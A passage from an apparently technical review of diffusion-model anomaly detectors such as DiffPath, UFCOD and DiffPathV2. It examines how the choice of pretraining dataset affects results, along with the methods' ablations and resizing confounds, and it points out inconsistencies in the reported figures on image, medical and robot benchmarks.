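| ImageNet | 1.799 | 1.309 | 1.945 |
| SVHN | 1.733 | 1.188 | 1.968 |
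| None (untrained) | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 |

A network that wasn't trained on faces gives most of them statistics within the wide range of CIFAR-10's photographs, much as in the example with a shared centre. Training on faces seems to move their statistics out of that range. The other two pairs separate well with any trained network.

This dependence on the base dataset is also evidence against the claim in Heng and colleagues' slides that a single model can approximate the scores of several distributions. If all four networks approximated the scores of faces and of CIFAR-10 photographs well, they should give similar results on that pair.

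The untrained network averages 0.501, which is close to chance, but its results on single tasks range from 0.310 to 0.693, so its outputs do depend on the images. The outputs for different datasets do not fall in separate regions, so a gain when one dataset is the inlier set is offset by a loss when the two datasets swap roles, and the average comes out near 0.5.

The comparison confounds the effect of the base dataset with that of resolution, because the ImageNet network works at 64 by 64 pixels and the others at 32 by 32. Resizing all images the same way therefore gives the ImageNet network enlarged, blurry inputs unlike the images it trained on. An ImageNet network that works at 32 by 32 might do better.

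In the same results, DiffPath averages 0.905 with a separate network trained on each inlier set (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA), below the 0.931 it gets with the CelebA network alone. The lower average is again due to the CIFAR-10 against CelebA task. On the other eleven tasks, the matched networks average 0.943 and the CelebA network 0.934, so training on the inliers helps DiffPath a little there.

### UFCOD step by step

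UFCOD, a detector from Li and colleagues, also reduces the amount of inlier data needed. It uses a single network trained on CelebA and keeps only about 100 reference images for each inlier set.

1. Run the network at ten noise levels and keep the noise predictions $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{10}$.
2. Compute the path energy $f_1=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2$ and the dynamics energy $f_2=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_{t+1}-\epsilon_t\rVert^2$. Each image becomes a point $f=(f_1,f_2)$ in the plane.
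3. Choose $m$ inliers as references, so that the average distance from an inlier to its nearest reference is small. The number is 150 for CIFAR-10, 100 for SVHN and 80 for CelebA.
4. Score a new image by its soft nearest distance to the reference points $f_i$:

$$n(f)=-T\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f-f_i\rVert}{T}\right),\qquad T=0.5 .$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the novelty score approaches the distance to the nearest reference. At higher temperatures, more references affect the score. One reference at distance 1 gives a score of 1, and two at that distance give 0.65, so an image close to many references counts as more familiar. In the experiments, the sum covers only the ten nearest references.

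One energy is the square of DiffPath's speed, and the other is the square of its path curvature, up to a factor that depends on the size of the time step. According to the paper, the method adds one fixed noise sample to each image, but the code repository, *UFCOD*, describes ten DDIM steps with the CelebA network released for DiffPath. The choice matters because added noise can hide differences between images.

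The soft distance is also a density estimate, although Li and colleagues present their approach as geometry instead of density. The sum inside the logarithm places a bump of shape $e^{-\text{distance}/T}$ on each reference, as a kernel density estimate does with Gaussian bumps. Apart from the restriction to ten neighbours, UFCOD ranks images by the negative logarithm of a density fitted to two statistics.

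### UFCOD's results and ablations

UFCOD averages 0.937 over the twelve tasks, against DiffPath's 0.931. Both methods average 0.883 on the six tasks without CelebA. UFCOD's small lead comes from the six tasks with CelebA's face images, where it averages 0.991 and DiffPath averages 0.979. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 remains near chance, at 0.547.

More notably, the paper reports that the second stage reaches 97% of the performance of the full inlier set while keeping only 100 reference images. Those references are chosen for coverage from a larger pool, so a user would have to collect more than 100 images. Picking references at random needs no larger pool. In an ablation that used plain distances, random selection lowered the average for CIFAR-10 and SVHN inliers only from 0.878 to 0.868, so a user with just 100 images would probably score about 0.01 lower.

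A method that picks references to minimise the largest distance to any inlier did much worse, averaging 0.806. It favours unusual inliers at the edges of the set, so outliers near those edges look familiar. Replacing plain distances with the soft distance raised the average from 0.878 to 0.893. Results varied by less than 5% for temperatures between 0.1 and 20.

Li and colleagues also tested subsets of DiffPath's six statistics, again with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the inlier sets.

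| Statistics | CIFAR-10 inliers | SVHN inliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.808 | 0.940 | 0.874 |
| First powers | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Squares (the two energies) | 0.835 | 0.980 | 0.908 |
| Third powers | 0.501 | 0.808 | 0.655 |
| Noise predictions only, three powers | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Differences only, three powers | 0.695 | 0.919 | 0.807 |

With few references, the squares alone do better than all six statistics. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the recommendation of Heng and colleagues to use six, because they compared the six with path curvature alone and used a different second stage. The squares omit the odd powers, which DiffPath needed to recognise photographic negatives. If UFCOD follows DDIM paths, as the repository indicates, it should fail to recognise negatives, as the one-dimensional version of DiffPath does.

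The paper explains the result with a theorem about Gaussian noise. If inliers' noise predictions are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and outliers' have a larger variance, the average squared prediction is the most precise unbiased estimate of the variance. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that outliers differ from inliers only in having a larger variance. The theorem also does not cover the dynamics energy.

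Another test compares the soft distance with other second-stage models. The soft distance averages 0.869 over four tasks, compared with 0.845 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.839 for a Gaussian mixture and 0.837 for nearest neighbours. The paper describes the test as changing only the scoring method, but the soft distance uses two statistics and the others use six. In the ablation, changing only the statistics made a difference of 3.4 points, enough to account for the whole gap.

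Some figures in the paper's text also disagree with its tables. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the text gives 0.881 in one place, but the main table gives 0.951. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the text gives 0.774 and the table gives 0.547. Differences of a point or less between UFCOD and DiffPath are therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

UFCOD's baselines are weaker than they would normally be because they are also tested on inlier sets they were not trained on. The paper trains each baseline on CIFAR-10 in one results table, SVHN in another and CelebA in a third, and tests it on all twelve tasks each time. In the main table, the likelihood bound of the CIFAR-10 network averages 0.580. Taking each inlier set's results from the network trained on it raises this average to 0.706, close to the 0.689 of Heng and colleagues. The claim that UFCOD nearly matches a baseline trained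 on the inlier set is stronger than the claim that it beats one trained on other data, and testing it requires a comparison with matched baselines.

### How UFCOD resized its images

Neither the paper nor the repository explains how images are resized, beyond giving an input size of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR and SVHN images are already that size, while CelebA and Textures images must be shrunk. Because no dataset needs enlarging, the blur that inflated some of DiffPath's ImageNet results should not arise.

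Shrinking images can leave traces, and seven of the twelve tasks compare shrunken images with images at their original size. UFCOD averages 0.972 on those seven, so the traces could explain part of its success. They are unlikely to fully explain its results on faces, because DiffPath's CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks also work at 32 pixels and both performed at chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

### Whether outliers always have more energy

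Li and colleagues claim that outliers consistently have higher energy than inliers, whatever the domain. This can't be true for a fixed network, because it gives an image the same energy whichever set counts as normal. The claim can hold with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set and SVHN as the outlier set, or with the two swapped, but not in both cases.

The paper's own averages show which direction fails.

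| Dataset | Path energy, mean | Path energy, standard deviation | Dynamics energy, mean | Dynamics energy, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.87 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.21 | 1.82 | 2.15 | 0.94 |
| CelebA | 5.62 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 1.12 |

Both energies rank inliers and outliers in the same order. Outliers have more energy than inliers when the inliers come from SVHN, and when the inliers are CIFAR-10 images and the outliers are faces. Outliers have less energy in the other three tasks formed from these datasets. The paper nevertheless cites this table as confirmation.

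The claim rests on a proposition that assumes the network was trained on the inliers. UFCOD's network meets that condition only in the tasks with CelebA inliers, and in those tasks the averages contradict the proposition, because faces have more energy than both other datasets. The supporting argument is that, far from the training data, the score has a larger norm and fluctuates more between noise levels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is an intuition and not a formal guarantee. Over-smooth images are a counterexample even for an ideal network trained on the inliers, because its noise predictions have smaller norms for them than for the inliers.

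UFCOD still works because it doesn't rely on that claim. Its novelty score measures distance from the references, so it can flag images with either too little energy, such as house numbers when faces are the inliers, or too much, such as faces when house numbers are the inliers.

However, the averages are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. Faces and house numbers differ by only 1.75 in mean path energy, with standard deviations of 2.31 and 1.24, yet UFCOD separates them almost perfectly in both directions. Two roughly bell-shaped distributions with those values would overlap heavily. Perhaps the features in the table were computed or scaled differently than in the main experiment.

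### Pretrained and retrained networks on medical images

Heng and colleagues warn that networks trained on everyday photographs may not suit medical images. Abdi and colleagues tested this with their five-step version of DiffPath by comparing a "single" pretrained model with networks retrained on each inlier set. The "single" model is in fact two networks, one for colour images and one for greyscale.

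| Network | Near-OOD average | Far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on one medical collection | 0.833 | 0.937 |
| Retrained on each inlier set | 0.778 | 0.983 |

The pretrained networks do better than the retrained ones on near-OOD tasks but worse on far-OOD tasks. Most of the far-OOD difference must come from the chest X-rays in the COVID-19 collection, where the pretrained greyscale network scores only 0.707. The pretrained scores on the other five collections are already at least 0.956, which leaves too little room for improvement to explain the gap.

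The near-OOD advantage may be partly artificial for colon tissue, one of the six inlier sets. The colour network trained on about 90,000 colon tissue images, the size of that collection's whole training set. Its training data therefore probably included the classes that later serve as outliers, though without labels.

For blood cells, the type of pretraining data made a large difference.

| Network trained on | Near-OOD AUROC, blood cells |
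|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.597 |
| All colour collections combined | 0.775 |
| Blood cells | 0.886 |
| Colon tissue | 0.896 |

A network trained on unrelated medical images did slightly better than one trained on the inliers, and both did much better than the ImageNet network. Combining the colour collections made the result worse, even though the mixture included blood cells. On pneumonia X-rays, the ImageNet network scored 0.456, a network trained on a mixture of the greyscale collections scored 0.597, and the pretrained network scored 0.868. Abdi and colleagues suggest that mixing datasets distorts the paths and flattens the bends that reveal subtle outliers, but they do not measure this.

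They also varied the number of healthy blood-cell images used for retraining. The pretrained network performed better until the retrained one had about 10,000 images, when the two performed similarly. This is a useful guide to when retraining becomes worthwhile, though it comes from a single inlier set.

The KL theorem requires a second noise predictor, which a density fitted to one network's output cannot supply. Abdi and colleagues are therefore wrong that fitting a density to the inliers keeps the theorem valid regardless of what the network was trained on. Their evidence for using a pretrained network is experimental.

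### Narrow and varied base datasets

Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues argue in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* that a more varied base dataset is not always better. Their detector, DiffPathV2, replaces the noise predictions in DiffPath's statistics with prediction errors. It also gives more weight to pixels where the image's structure less resembles the accumulated noise predictions. It averages 0.949 with a CelebA network and 0.760 with an ImageNet network.

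Nearly all of this gap comes from the tasks with CIFAR-10 inliers. On the eight tasks with SVHN or CelebA inliers, the two networks average 0.939 and 0.929. But on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the CelebA network scores 0.994 and the ImageNet network scores 0.001.

Both values are suspicious. An AUROC of 0.001 means that the detector separates the two datasets almost perfectly but in the wrong order, even though neither network was trained on either dataset. Without the pixel weighting, the CelebA network scores 0.527. In the same comparison, a diffusion likelihood that Abdi and colleagues reimplemented with the same preprocessing scores 1.000 with ImageNet and 0.000 with CelebA, whereas likelihoods elsewhere score close to 0.5. A likely explanation is that the experiments processed the two CIFAR datasets differently, although only the code could confirm this. Javid and colleagues later reran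 DiffPathV2 and got 0.535, which is consistent with this explanation.

CelebA's success has also led to conflicting descriptions of it. Barkley and colleagues describe SCOPED's model as trained once on a diverse dataset, while the DiffPathV2 paper attributes the success to CelebA's narrow content and consistent structure. CelebA is large, but it contains only faces. Its strong results with DiffPath reflect a benchmark full of faces, so they are weak evidence that either variety or narrowness in the training data helps.

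The same question arises outside vision, in SCOPED's experiments on simulated robots. Barkley and colleagues used the same four kinds of recording as DUO's robot tests: random, medium, medium-replay and expert. They found that the medium-replay data, the most varied of the four, did not produce the best detector. It consistently did worse for the Hopper and Walker robots and helped only in some cases for the Ant. Expert recordings gave sharper boundaries.

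They suggest that expert movement covers a broad but coherent range, while replay data mixes in noisy and inconsistent attempts. But the same recording seems to have served as both the training data and the inlier set. A more varied recording then changes the task as well as the network, because a wider range of movements counts as normal and fewer outliers fall outside it. Testing the effect of the base dataset alone would require keeping the inlier set fixed and changing only the training data, as Heng and colleagues did with images.

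On a different set of robot tasks, SCOPED reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all ten comparisons. Some compared easy and hard versions of a task with the same physics, and others compared two controllers trained on the same task with different random seeds. This sensitivity could be a nuisance in use, because retraining a robot's controller might trigger alarms even if the robot still does the same job equally well.

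### When to reuse a network and when to train one

Reusing a model makes most sense when inliers are scarce, the base dataset contains similar kinds of images, and the expected outliers look clearly different from the inliers. With UFCOD, setup then takes about ten seconds for 100 reference images, at about 0.1 seconds each, whereas training its CelebA network took 800,000 iterations.

Training on the inliers is more attractive when thousands of them are available or no suitable base dataset exists. In Heng and colleagues' experiments, MSMA, which trains a network for each inlier set, scored 1.4 points higher than DiffPath with the CelebA network and 9.5 points higher than DiffPath with the ImageNet network. The 1.4-point gap could disappear with different second-stage settings. The 9.5-point gap is a fairer estimate of how much performance drops when the network was trained on none of the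 benchmark's datasets, although it also reflects differences in resolution and method.

Training on the inliers is not enough to detect outliers that differ only in content. DiffPath scored 0.604 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with a network trained on CIFAR-10, barely above the 0.590 it scored with a network trained on CelebA. EigenScore and DUO reached about 0.88 on this pair with networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the statistic must also use what the network has learned about the inliers.

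Because the network is fixed, each image's statistics never change. A user can therefore compute them once for any unrelated images and check whether those images' statistics fall inside the inliers' range, as those of faces did among CIFAR-10 photographs. If they do, refitting the second stage will not help, and the user needs another statistic or another network.
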